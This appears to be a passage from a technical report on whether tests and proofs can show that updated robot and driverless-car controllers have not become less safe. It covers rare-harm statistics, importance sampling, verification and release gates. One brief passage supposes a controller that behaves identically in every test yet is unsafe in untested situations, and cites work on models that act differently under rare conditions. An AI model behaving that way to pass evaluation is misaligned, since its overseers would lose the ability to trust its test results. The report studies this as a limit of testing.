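To measure what share of regressions the simulation catches, the maker needs to take some of the candidates that failed in simulation and run them on real robots, in a fenced area with nobody inside. Regressions found after release aren't enough on their own, because those candidates had all passed in simulation, so the share caught would be zero however good the suite was. The maker could create more regressed candidates by fine-tuning without the old data, but many of those would be bad enough to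 fail in almost any simulator.

Smaller regressions are more informative but take more episodes to confirm. Reliably detecting a fall in success rate from 90% to 80% takes about 200 real episodes per version, so testing 40 pairs of versions would take 16,000 episodes, or about 530 hours of robot time at two minutes each. That is too much for every update, but a manufacturer with ten test robots could do it in under three days of continuous running and repeat it only after a major change to the simulator.

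## Can a feasible number of tests show that rare harm has not increased?

About 200 episodes per version can reveal a fall in success rate from 90% to 80%, but injuries are much rarer than crooked boxes. If the warehouse robot injures someone once in 100,000 episodes, both versions will almost certainly injure no one in a test of that size, even if the candidate injures people twice as often. A maker can seldom run enough ordinary episodes to show that an update hasn't made such harm more common. It needs far fewer if it accepts extra assumptions, and the disagreement is mostly about which assumptions are reasonable.

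### What a clean record shows

Suppose a robot completes n episodes without injuring anyone. If its true injury rate is p and the episodes are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate still reasonably compatible with the record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If n test episodes pass without an injury, the 95% upper bound on the injury rate is about 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly. After 400 episodes without an injury, the rate could still be as high as 0.75%, which at 200 episodes a day would mean an injury on most days. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 episodes without an injury.

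A robot that meets this standard can easily fail the test. One that injures someone once in 200,000 episodes on average has a 22% chance of completing 300,000 episodes without an injury. After one injury, the upper bound rises to about 4.7 ÷ n, so the maker would need about 474,000 episodes in total, without a second injury.

### Comparing two rare rates

A regression gate has to compare the candidate with the incumbent, which is harder. The difference between two observed rates has a standard deviation of about √((p₁ + p₂) ÷ n), where p₁ and p₂ are the true rates and n is the number of episodes per version. For a one-sided test with a 5% error rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real increase, the true difference must be 1.645 + 0.842 times as large as that standard deviation. Solving for n gives

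n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

For a doubling from 1 to 2 injuries in 100,000 episodes, this is 6.19 × 0.00003 ÷ 0.00001², or about 1.9 million episodes per version. Five robots would need about five years to run them. The whole fleet of 500 could run them in 19 days, but only after the maker had released the update to everyone. During the test, the incumbent would injure about 19 people and the candidate about 37.

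A non-inferiority test with a tolerance of 1 in 100,000 takes about 1.2 million episodes per version if the two versions are equally safe. Sequential tests can stop sooner when the difference is large, but they don't reduce the number of episodes to a few thousand.

Simulators are fast enough to run millions of episodes. Kim completed 30,000 in under 14 hours on one workstation. At that speed, running both versions for 1.9 million episodes each would take about ten weeks on one workstation, or less than a day on 100. But the simulator would have to accurately model events that happen once in 100,000 real episodes, and the maker would have very few real cases to check it against.

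### Hundreds of millions of miles

The same problem became well known through driverless cars. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far these cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety relative to American drivers. The rates for American drivers were 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
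|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers (80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the smallest figure in the deaths column and about 500 years to cover the largest, 11 billion miles. Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles autonomously between 2009 and 2015. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety before release by test driving alone. The 11 billion miles is optimistic because the calculation treats the human death rate as exactly known. A regression gate would need more miles because it must compare two uncertain rates.

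Ten years later, Waymo has driven far enough to answer some of these questions. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and in 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. Waymo says it still hasn't driven enough to compare fatal crashes separately.

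That record is strong evidence about Waymo's cars as a group, but it pools many software releases. Waymo explains that splitting the miles would reduce the statistical power of its analysis. Suppose the newest release had driven 10 million of those miles and had twice the usual rate of injury crashes. The pooled rate would rise only from 0.67 to about 0.69 per million miles. The release would have about 13 injury crashes instead of 7, and a test of its miles alone, with a 5% false-alarm rate, would detect the increase about two times in three. The release would probably have no serious crashes whether or not its rate had doubled.

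The record is therefore stronger evidence for the process that produced the releases than for the newest release. Waymo uses it this way, judging each candidate release by its safety framework and later using the road results to check that framework. The record also includes miles driven by the release that drove past stopped school buses.

### Searching for failures

A maker can search for rare failures instead of waiting for them, as ANYbotics did with Surrealist and Kim did by focusing on borderline conditions. If the search finds a scene in which the robot hits a person with the updated controller but not with the current one, the maker has good reason to block the update, even without knowing how often the scene occurs.

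The results of a search don't estimate a robot's failure rate in use. Kim's arm succeeded in 33.3% of episodes spread evenly over the test conditions and 63.9% of those in the focused search, but neither figure estimates its success rate in a factory. Adding the focused episodes improved Kim's risk model only modestly. Given one failed and one successful episode, the model rated the failed one as riskier 78% of the time, up from 75%, though the two figures come from different sets of episodes.

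A search that finds no dangerous failure is reassuring only if it would probably have found one had it existed. The maker can check this by running the search on controllers with known regressions, as it would when checking a simulator.

### Weighting rare scenes by how often they happen

Suppose the warehouse robot's collisions all happen when somebody stands behind it as it turns. Somebody does so in one episode in 1,000, and the incumbent hits the person in 1% of those episodes, so its overall collision rate is 1 in 100,000. The maker can limit its simulations to those turns. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% then takes about 1,800 episodes per version instead of 1.9 million. Dividing the collision rates from these simulations by 1,000 gives the overall rates.

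Importance sampling extends this to many kinds of scene. Testers run dangerous scenes more often than they occur in service, then give each result a weight:

weight = how often the scene occurs in service ÷ how often it occurs in the tests

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed episodes divided by the total number of episodes. It is correct on average if the frequencies are right and every scene that can occur in service has some chance of appearing in the tests. If the maker's frequencies are wrong, a candidate that hits more people behind it and fewer in the aisle could look safer when it isn't.

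He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, used this method on a simulated four-legged robot. They trained a small network on earlier failures to predict which bumps and dips were risky, and the test program chose those more often from 10,000 combinations of position, width and height. They then trained a second controller on risky terrain to take over from the original when the predicted risk was high. In about 120,000 weighted episodes for each system, the estimated failure rate fell from 3.58 per 10,000 episodes with the original controller alone to 1.47 with both.

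By the formula above, about 70,000 ordinary episodes per version would have been enough to detect a difference this large, so the result doesn't show how many episodes the weighting saved. The new system did better on average, succeeding in 681 episodes that the original had failed, but it also regressed in 335 episodes, failing where the original had succeeded. These are raw counts from deliberately difficult terrain, so they don't indicate the rates to expect in service.

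The researchers had only 50 weighted trials on a real arm that placed a banana on a plate. The estimated failure rate fell from 11.15% (95% interval 6.2% to 16.7%) to 3.72% (1.3% to 6.6%). The weights were so uneven that, by a standard measure, the 50 trials were equivalent to about 12 equally weighted ones. The same risk network guided the training, the switching and the tests. If it wrongly rates a kind of scene as safe, that kind of scene will seldom appear in any of them, and the estimated failure rate can look low and steady until a single failure with a very large weight occurs.

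Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, limit the size of the weights by drawing a fixed share of the tests from normal conditions. This lets them prove an upper bound on the failure rate:

bound = weighted failure rate + √(2V × ln(2/β) ÷ N) + 7W × ln(2/β) ÷ (3 × (N − 1))

Here N is the number of episodes, V is the variance of the weighted results, W is the largest possible weight, and β is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. In a simulated braking test with a true failure rate of 0.845%, running ten times as many episodes brought the bound about ten times closer to that rate, compared with about three times closer for ordinary sampling.

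The gain was much smaller for a simulated drone that had to stay within a height range. After a million flights, the weighted method gave a bound of 1.38% and ordinary sampling gave 1.43%. The true rate was about 1.37%. The search for dangerous starting conditions had missed some failures, so the researchers drew only 15% of the flights from the region it had identified.

This guarantee suits failure rates near 1% better than very rare harm. At 95% confidence, the last term of the formula is always more than 8.6 ÷ N. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 would therefore take at least 860,000 episodes, more than the rule of three requires when no failures occur.

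### Counting near misses

Near misses are more common than injuries, so comparing their rates between versions takes fewer episodes. If the robot comes within 5 centimetres of someone once in 1,000 episodes, detecting a doubling takes about 18,500 episodes per version, a hundredth of the number needed for injuries. Margins, such as the robot's closest distance to a person, can provide even more information because every episode has one. The predicted collision rate that Favarò and colleagues describe also uses near misses.

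Comparing near misses instead of injuries works if near misses lead to injuries about equally often with both controllers, but retraining can change that. Suppose the updated controller has half as many near misses as the current one because it usually keeps the robot further from people, but it brakes later when somebody does get close. If each near miss is then four times as likely to end in an injury, injuries double.

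Waymo's figures show how much such a ratio can vary. Among human drivers, about 6% of injury crashes involve a serious injury or death, but among Waymo's cars the share is under 2%, based on only about three serious crashes. Using the human ratio to predict Waymo's serious crashes would have given more than three times the actual number. That error would have overestimated the harm, but with a retrained robot the same method might underestimate it.

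### Starting with confidence from earlier evidence

The rule of three uses no prior knowledge about the candidate controller. Bayesian methods start from what the reviewers already believe and update it with the test results. In conservative Bayesian inference, the reviewers state only a limited belief, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior distribution that fits it.

Suppose they are 90% sure that the candidate injures someone in at most one episode in a million, and want to be 95% sure that the rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000. In the least favourable case, the rate is exactly one in a million if they are right and just over 1 in 100,000 if they are wrong. After n clean episodes, their confidence is

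0.9 × A ÷ (0.9 × A + 0.1 × B)

where A is (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ and B is (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ, the chances of a clean record in the two cases. It reaches 95% after about 83,000 episodes instead of 300,000. If the reviewers are only 50% sure at the start, they need about 327,000, so the method saves nothing without strong prior evidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly finds that high prior confidence could make the required test mileage for driverless cars feasible.

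*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) suggests drawing the starting confidence from sources outside road testing, such as verification of a simple safety subsystem. This would suit a warehouse robot whose safety layer hasn't changed. Using the incumbent's record instead requires assuming that the candidate is no worse. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) makes a "no-worse-than" assumption for a driverless car that stays in one city as winter turns to spring. For a retrained controller, that assumption is nearly what the gate is supposed to establish.

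The records must also distinguish between types of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes. In their example log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor intervenes needlessly twice and misses a danger twice. A coarser log would record only the total of four failures. They found that even cautious use of such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. A robot maker should therefore record needless stops and missed people separately.

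### Situations the tests never reach

All these methods need to connect the tests to the situations in which harm could occur. Liu, in *Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions* (2026), proves that test results can't supply this connection by themselves. For example, two controllers could behave identically in every situation the tests can reach, even though only one of them is safe around a group of children. If no test includes such a group, both controllers produce the same results however many episodes the maker runs, so no analysis of those results can tell them apart.

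The number of test episodes the maker needs to encounter a rare situation grows roughly in proportion to its rarity. If the situation comes up once in 20,000 test episodes, the maker needs about 60,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI models whose behaviour depends on conditions that are rare in testing but common in use.

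These proofs show that a dangerous controller could pass, not that one is likely to. Retraining on parcels probably won't produce a controller that behaves perfectly in every test and attacks children. But the maker's reason for thinking so is an assumption about how such controllers behave, which Liu calls a bridge assumption. Robot testers usually rely on several:

| Assumption | Example | How it could be wrong |
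|---|---|---|
| The tests cover the conditions of service | Every customer's aisles resemble the test aisles | A customer starts letting in school groups |
| Similar scenes produce similar behaviour | Tests in bright and dim light also cover the levels between | The controller depends on a shadow that appears only at some levels |
| Simulated behaviour carries over to the robot | A controller that stops for a simulated person stops for a real one | Real clothing blends into the shelves |
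| The safety layer works whatever the controller does | The robot slows near people under every version | The layer doesn't detect a small child |

*CORE-RL* (2026) certifies a learned controller only for a declared range of operating conditions and a specified class of noise. The warehouse robot's safety case is similarly limited to aisles shared with trained staff. To rely on that limit, the maker would have to ensure that customers switch the robot off during school tours.

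## Does safety evidence for the old version cover the new one?

Suppose the maker of the warehouse robot spends six weeks gathering safety evidence for the deployed version. It measures braking distances, sets the monitor's alarm thresholds, and proves that a small network, which sets the robot's speed from measured distances, keeps the robot away from people. The maker then retrains both this network and the large controller. Repeating all this work would take another six weeks, and by then the next version may be ready. Reusing the old evidence is much quicker, but it assumes that everything the old tests and proofs relied on still holds after the update.

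Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, argue that a safety-critical model needs a complete re-evaluation after every update unless its maker can guarantee beforehand that the update preserves the required behaviour. They add that this is often impractical because it costs too much, takes too long or needs training data the maker can't get. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Improves the Robot?*, a survey of robots that improve themselves, accept reusing old safety evidence only while the assumptions behind it still hold. Reuse is therefore useful mainly when a maker can check those assumptions for less than it would cost to repeat the evaluation.

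### What a proof covers

A test covers only the inputs somebody tried, while a proof about a neural controller covers every input in a stated region, such as all distances to a person between 0.5 and 5 metres at all speeds up to 2 metres per second. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) contrasts such proofs with ordinary machine learning, where a few errors on the test set are tolerable.

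Some proofs concern only the network's output, for example that it never commands more than 1 metre per second when a person is within 2 metres. A typical verifier works like this:

1. It divides the region into cells.
2. For each cell, it calculates limits that the output can't exceed for any input in the cell.
3. If the limits meet the requirement, it moves on. If they are too loose to decide, it splits the cell and tries again.

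Other proofs concern the robot's path, and these also need a model of how the robot moves. In reachability analysis, which *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) describes, the verifier calculates a set that contains every state the robot could be in after each time step, and checks whether the set overlaps with the unsafe states. A barrier certificate makes it unnecessary to follow the path. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, define it as a function B with three properties:

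- B(x) ≤ 0 for every permitted starting state x
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x
- B(next state) ≤ λ × B(x) for every state x that isn't unsafe, including the starting states, where λ is a constant between 0 and 1

If B starts at or below zero, it can never rise above zero, so the robot never reaches an unsafe state.

These proofs can take a long time. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) notes that exact verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks, a common type, so no known method is fast for all of them. Faster methods calculate looser limits and may fail to prove that a safe controller is safe. A failed proof is therefore evidence of danger only if the verifier also finds an input that breaks the requirement.

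### Carrying a margin over to the new version

The maker can sometimes extend an old proof to a new controller without repeating it. Suppose the proof shows that the incumbent keeps the robot at least 0.70 metres from a person, and the limit is 0.50 metres. The spare margin is 0.20 metres. The argument has three steps:

1. Find e, the largest difference between the two controllers' commands for any input in the region.
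2. Find L, the most that the robot's motion can magnify such a difference. The two paths are then never more than L × e apart.
3. Check that L × e is smaller than the spare margin. If it is, the new controller also respects the limit.

If L is 3, the commands must differ by less than 0.20 ÷ 3, or about 0.067 metres per second, for the old proof to cover the candidate. A candidate that differs by at most 0.05 could shift the path by up to 0.15 metres, leaving the robot at least 0.55 metres from the person. If the difference can reach 0.10, the path could shift by 0.30 metres, and the old proof no longer covers the candidate, though it may still be safe. *Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations* (2025) cites a bound of this kind on the difference between a controller's path and that of a neural network trained to approximate it.

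L depends on how differences build up over time. Suppose a command difference of one unit moves the robot by b in one time step, and any existing difference between the paths is multiplied by a at each step. After T steps,

L = b × (1 + a + a² + … + aᵀ⁻¹)

*Safe-by-Repair* (2021) uses a similar sum to limit how far a repaired controller can carry a system from its starting point. This table assumes that b is 0.3, T is 50 and the spare margin is 0.20 metres:

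| a | What happens to a small difference | L | Largest command difference allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | It shrinks | 3.0 | 0.067 |
| 1.0 | It stays the same | 15 | 0.013 |
| 1.1 | It grows | 349 | 0.0006 |

The method works well for a robot that corrects small deviations but is almost useless for one that amplifies them. *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (Davydov, 2025) shows how to prove that a system with a neural controller corrects them, using the example of a pendulum balanced upright. Walking is harder, because a tiny difference can decide whether a foot lands on a step or misses it.

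As with the pinned baseline, the maker needs to measure e from the version it proved safe, not from the latest release, because two changes of 0.05 in the same direction add up to 0.10. If an update is meant to change how the robot moves near people, the difference will probably exceed the margin there, where the proof matters most.

### Proving how far two networks differ

Differential verification proves a limit on how much the two networks' outputs can differ over the whole input region. Running both networks on 1,000 test inputs can't prove this, because the largest difference may occur at an input nobody tried. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) calls two networks ε-equivalent if their outputs differ by less than ε for every input in a stated set. Early work on the problem compared networks that read 64-pixel images of digits and had 84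 ReLU units between them.

Calculating limits for each network separately and subtracting them can overstate how much the networks differ. If both speed commands lie between 0.4 and 0.6 in some cell, subtraction shows only that they differ by at most 0.2, even if the networks are identical. *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen, 2020) describes a method that bounds the difference directly, with a speedup of many orders of magnitude. Its main use was to check that a compressed network still behaves like the original. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) found that tracking the difference directly didn't help prove that two classifiers always choose the same answer, so the technique should work better for a network that outputs a speed than for one that chooses between "go" and "stop".

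A verifier can also reuse parts of the old proof. A network and its updated version behave alike on most inputs, so their proofs are related (*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, 2023). If the old proof split the region into 500 cells, for example, the verifier can begin with those 500. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (2020), which applies such reuse to automated driving, reports that in the best case the new proof took 0.16% of the original time, or under six seconds for a proof that took an hour. The work assumes fine-tuning in very small steps. After a large change, the verifier may be unable to keep many of the old results (*Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, 2023).

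### Recent work on controllers

Two recent methods calculate, before retraining, how far each weight can move without breaking a requirement, then keep training inside those limits. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) tests this approach on small grid games. In one, an agent learns to cross a frozen lake of 16 squares without falling into holes, then learns a second lake with holes in other places. After ordinary fine-tuning, it still chose safe moves in 88% of the first lake's dangerous squares, but only 10% of its episodes there were safe. With the limits on its weights, every episode on the first lake was safe, and it learned the second lake just as well. The guarantee requires a complete list of dangerous situations and the safe actions in each. Such a list is impossible to write for a warehouse, though it is easy for a lake of 16 squares.

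Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues developed the underlying method on image and text classifiers. The calculated limits become less precise as networks get deeper, so the early layers of a deep network may be unable to change at all. In their experiments with ResNet18, a standard image network, they retrained only the last layer for later tasks. Large robot models are rarely updated that way. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments with π0.5, for example, every round of training could change all the weights.

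*VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) deals with a changed site. In its example, a certificate guarantees a simulated robot in a nine-room warehouse at least an 88% chance of getting from one room to the next without hitting a wall. Then something unknown, such as spilled water, affects a third room. The certificate gives every position a value, which is at most 1 at the start and tends to fall as the robot moves. The chance of ever reaching a position with a value of v or more is therefore at most 1 ÷ v. If the lowest value in the affected room is 3.33, the robot has at most a 30% chance of entering it. The old certificate then still guarantees at least a 70% chance of success, whatever the water does, and calculating this takes about a thousandth of the time needed to produce a new certificate.

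But a reduced guarantee may be too weak to use. For a trip across the warehouse, the guarantee for the original route through the wet room fell to zero. The best alternative route went through four other doorways, with guarantees of 88%, 84%, 75% and 62%. Multiplying these gives a guaranteed chance of arriving safely of only 34%.

Lv and colleagues repair the certificate instead. When a permanent new obstacle appears, they leave the controller and certificate unchanged everywhere except in a box around it. Inside the box, they first adjust only the last layer of the certificate. If that fails, they adjust the controller too, and as a last resort they retrain both for the box alone. They then check that the robot can enter and leave the box safely. The method succeeded with all five obstacles on each of four small benchmarks, which include a pendulum and a car climbing a hill. The controllers'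 average reward fell by 16.2%.

Retraining from scratch finished within two hours in only three cases. In those, the repairs were 17.3 times faster on average, with speedups ranging from about 3.5 to 26 times. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) also saved time by reusing proofs, in a simulated platoon of vehicles. It kept the existing controllers when new vehicles joined, which cut verification from 236 seconds to 61.

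These controllers steer systems that a few numbers can describe, while a vision-language-action model such as π0.5 has billions of parameters. The main obstacle may be that to prove something about a controller that acts on camera images, the maker would have to define the region mathematically, and nobody can write a formula for every image that might show a child behind a pallet. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026) notes a similar mismatch in safety filters, which often assume known dynamics and explicit measurements of the robot's state. A large black-box model supplies neither. For now, the warehouse robot's maker could reuse a proof about its small speed-control network but not about the model that decides how to pick up a box.

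### What else an update can invalidate

Hobbs and colleagues argued that a maker doesn't have to verify the safety layer again after changing the main controller. Two surveys from October 2026 set stricter requirements. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, hold that release tests must run the updated policy together with its monitor, its fallback and its filter, which is the part of the safety layer that checks commands. Zhou and colleagues would also include the software that processes sensor readings and the interface that turns the model's outputs into commands. Both positions can be right, because the proof of the layer's calculations still holds after an update, but the update may have changed the robot those calculations describe.

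A monitor can miss more failures after a controller update, even if the monitor itself hasn't changed. Suppose its warning score averages 10 in the incumbent's successful episodes and 16 in its failed ones, with a standard deviation of 2 in both. The maker sets the alarm at 13.3, which flags 5% of successes and catches 91% of failures. The candidate moves more smoothly, and all its scores are 2 points lower. The monitor now flags 0.4% of successes but catches only 64% of failures. The maker has to set the threshold again, using both successful and failed episodes of the candidate. Zhou and colleagues also warn against raising a threshold just to reduce interventions, because this can hide declining safety. Even a well-calibrated monitor provides limited evidence of safety. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) points out that a guarantee about a monitor's warning rate does not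 prove that the robot is safe in changed conditions.

The safety layer predicts where a command will take the robot. If retraining changes how stiffly the arm responds to contact, the same command can produce a different movement, and the prediction will be wrong. Gao and colleagues single out this kind of update as a challenge because it can affect stability even though the controller's structure stays the same.

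The fallback may depend on how the old controller moves the robot. Suppose engineers tested the warehouse robot's emergency stance from thousands of moments in the old controller's walk. If the new one takes longer strides, the fallback may have to take over with one foot much further forward than in any of those tests. The engineers should trigger the fallback at many points in the new walk, including the worst ones they can find.

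The robot may also enter situations that the old tests never covered. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (Lippi, 2026) describes how a neural controller's own actions change the range of states it meets, and can lead it into states unlike those in its training data. If the incumbent always stopped at gaps narrower than 1.5 metres and the candidate walks through them, the incumbent's clean record contains no evidence about what happens inside a narrow gap.

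Gao and colleagues note that an updated policy may reach states outside the data used to validate a learned simulator, in which case the simulator needs validating again even though it hasn't changed.

Finally, an update that improves accuracy can still invalidate old evidence about particular inputs. A typical robustness proof for an image classifier shows that it still labels a certain picture correctly if every pixel becomes slightly brighter or darker. Yan and colleagues found that even a much more accurate classifier gets some pictures wrong that its predecessor got right. A robustness proof for one of those pictures doesn't hold for the new classifier, which gets even the unaltered picture wrong. Similarly, a person-detection network could improve on average but lose its robustness to dim light for people wearing one kind of clothing.

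### Deciding what to renew

*Physical AI* (2026), a different survey with a similar title, lists wear, new loads, changed surroundings, repairs and updated policies as changes that may invalidate a release record. It says the record should include the hardware and software versions, the operating limits, the remaining risks and what nobody tested. Without such a record, the maker can't tell which assumptions an update has broken. For the warehouse robot, a reasonable division would be:

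| What changes | Evidence to renew | Evidence that may still hold |
|---|---|---|
| The controller's weights | The regression suite, the comparison with the incumbent, proofs about the controller, alarm thresholds, reaction times and the switch to the fallback | Tests of brakes and mechanical stops, if speeds and loads stay within the tested range |
| The training data, to add new objects or places | Everything for new weights, plus the list of hazards, tests of the new objects or places, and the monitor's examples of familiar scenes | The same tests of brakes and mechanical stops |
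| A sensor | Detection rates and delays, the required stopping distance, and every test that used images from the old sensor | Proofs that start from measured positions, if the new measurement errors are no larger than the proof allows |
| The gripper | Drop tests, contact forces, the maximum load, braking with that load, and the robot's outline in collision checks | Tests of how well the robot detects people, if the gripper doesn't block the camera |
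| The site | Tests that depend on the floor, lighting, layout or people present, and any estimate of how often rare situations occur | Tests of motors and brakes on their own, and proofs for unchanged areas that the robot still enters in the same way |

The last column shows what the maker may reuse once it has checked the condition. Easy tests are worth repeating every time. If a simulated suite runs overnight, an engineer could easily spend longer arguing that the old results still apply. Reuse is worth the trouble for evidence that is hard to produce, such as a proof that takes days or a brake test that wears out a robot.

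*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* suggests measuring how much a robot's safety depends on its learned controller by the share of critical hazards with a barrier that works without the controller, such as a mechanical stop or an independent speed limit. If eight of ten critical hazards have such a barrier, retraining mainly puts the safety evidence for the other two in doubt. The maker still has to confirm that the eight barriers work with the new controller.

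Evidence for individual releases also doesn't guarantee safety over the robot's whole life. Zhou and colleagues show that the chance of at least one violation over several rounds of updates is at most the sum of the chances in each round. If each of 12 monthly releases has at most a 1% chance of causing a serious collision, the chance of at least one such collision during the year is at most 12%. The sum is valid only if each monthly figure is true of the version then in service, so it can't include an old figure that nobody has rechecked.

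Changes that are acceptable separately can also exceed the safety margin when combined. In the earlier example, the spare margin was 0.20 metres, and the retrained network could use up to 0.15 metres of it. Suppose the maker also installs a cheaper distance sensor whose errors can be 0.08 metres larger. Each change fits within the margin, but together they could use 0.23 metres, so the robot might come within 0.47 metres of a person. The maker has to subtract both from the same 0.20 metres, even if different teams approved them in different months.

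## Is it better to block an update beforehand or reverse it afterwards?

A strict gate stops good updates as well as bad ones. If it wrongly refuses the new parcel-handling controller, the warehouse robots will keep dropping parcels for weeks while the maker retrains and tests again. Some makers would therefore use a loose gate or none, watch the robots closely after each release, and roll back any version that does worse. But rollback starts only after something has gone wrong. By then the robot may have crushed a box or hit somebody, which reinstalling the old software won't undo.

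### Twelve damaged updates

The most direct comparison of the two methods comes from *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*. In its experiment, two simulated robot arms had to fit a peg into a hole. The researchers trained the controller from four random seeds, for 13 rounds each, and every round produced a candidate. In rounds 5, 8 and 11 they damaged the candidate by adding random noise to its parameters. They ran all of this under three release policies:

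- Release everything. Each candidate replaces the version in service.
- Gate. The candidate goes into service only if, over 30 fresh episodes each, its average reward is within 10% of the incumbent's.
- Rollback. Each candidate goes into service, but the previous version returns if reward falls more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds.

Reward here is the simulator's running score for progress on the task. The researchers used it because the arms completed the task so rarely that a sound controller and a damaged one could both have a success rate of zero.

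| | Release everything | Gate | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged versions stopped or reversed | 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Undamaged versions refused or reversed | none | 22.5% | none |
| Average fall in reward in the damaged round | 14.5% | none (a 1% rise) | 17.6% |
| Average rounds until reward recovered | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

Rollback didn't reduce the drop in reward, because it acts only after the damaged version is in service. It also didn't shorten the recovery, because the next round of training usually repaired the damage. In one of the 12 unprotected cases, reward didn't recover during the study, and the average recovery time excludes that case. A manufacturer that retrains once a month couldn't rely on such a quick repair, so rollback would probably matter more in a warehouse than it did here.

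All three misses came from one seed, where the falls of 9.5%, 6.0% and 13.4% were within the detector's 15% limit. The researchers then tried milder damage on the final controller from each seed, three times at each level. The detector triggered in 11 of 12 tests at a noise scale of 0.5, the level used in the main experiment. It triggered in five of 12 at 0.35 and in none at 0.2 or below. It also never triggered on an undamaged controller.

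Small declines can also add up unnoticed, because the median falls with them. Two lasting drops of 12%, a few rounds apart, would leave the robot 23% worse without triggering an alarm, so this detector needs a pinned baseline too.

### How much the experiment proves

The gate stopped all 12 damaged versions, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers chose enough noise to push a damaged version well outside the gate's 10% tolerance, and in the gate's own tests the damage reduced reward by 16.0% to 36.4%. They acknowledge that this nearly guaranteed the result. If the 12 cases were independent, a gate that misses 22% of such damage would still have a 5% chance of stopping them all, and they may not be independent because they came from only four training runs.

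Random noise also degrades the whole controller, whereas retraining often makes one skill worse and another better, which is harder to detect from the average reward.

The 22.5% figure is also hard to interpret. Each run had ten undamaged candidates, and the gate refused none in two of the runs, four in another and five in the last. If every run had the same underlying refusal rate, the chance of two or more runs without a refusal would be only about 3%. The runs therefore probably differed in some way, and another maker's rate could be far from 22.5%. It is also unknown whether the nine refused candidates were good. If ordinary training had made the controller worse in all nine cases, every refusal would have been correct.

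Finally, reward doesn't measure harm, so a candidate could score within 10% of the incumbent while pressing the peg much harder. The paper's safety shield, which paralysed the robot in a separate test, didn't run in this experiment.

The researchers conclude that a maker should use both a gate before deployment and rollback after it. That seems right, though it follows mostly from the order of events, because a gate can check an update before anyone is exposed to it and a detector can't.

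### Other gates that researchers have measured

Yu measured how often a gate makes a false promotion, meaning that it accepts a version no better than the one it replaces. The tests used AgenticRobotics, a system in which an AI agent manages the training and testing of robot controllers. Yu compared several rules for choosing among eight saved versions of a simulated controller:

| Rule for accepting a new version | False promotions per run | Success of the version chosen |
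|---|---|---|
| Must score 12 points higher | 0.001 | 50.0% |
| Must score 8 points higher | 0.005 | 51.8% |
| Must pass a sequential test | 0.067 | 53.9% |
| None, take the last version | not applicable | 60.0% |

The stricter the rule, the fewer false promotions and the worse the final choice. Strict rules refuse a lot of real improvements. In a separate calculation for a version that was truly eight points better, the 12-point rule accepted it only 31% of the time on the basis of 100 episodes. The sequential test accepted it 61% of the time but took 920 episodes on average. (The 60% for taking the last version is flattering, since that version happened to be the best.)

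Luo and colleagues describe a similar result by Ma and Wu (2026), who tested two gates on the same stream of controller updates for a simplified pushing task. The very cautious gate accepted none of the updates, and the less cautious one accepted 31.6%. In separate runs, the controller learned better when it adopted every update than with either gate.

Wang and colleagues found the opposite when they started with a training method that tended to make the controller worse. Over six rounds, average success on one set of tasks fell by 13.8 percentage points when they accepted every update and by 2.2 points with a strict gate. One run without a gate ended at 1.2% success, while the matching run with a gate ended at 55%. These results don't really conflict with Yu's, because a gate helps more when training often goes wrong. A maker can estimate how often that happens from its own past candidate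 updates.

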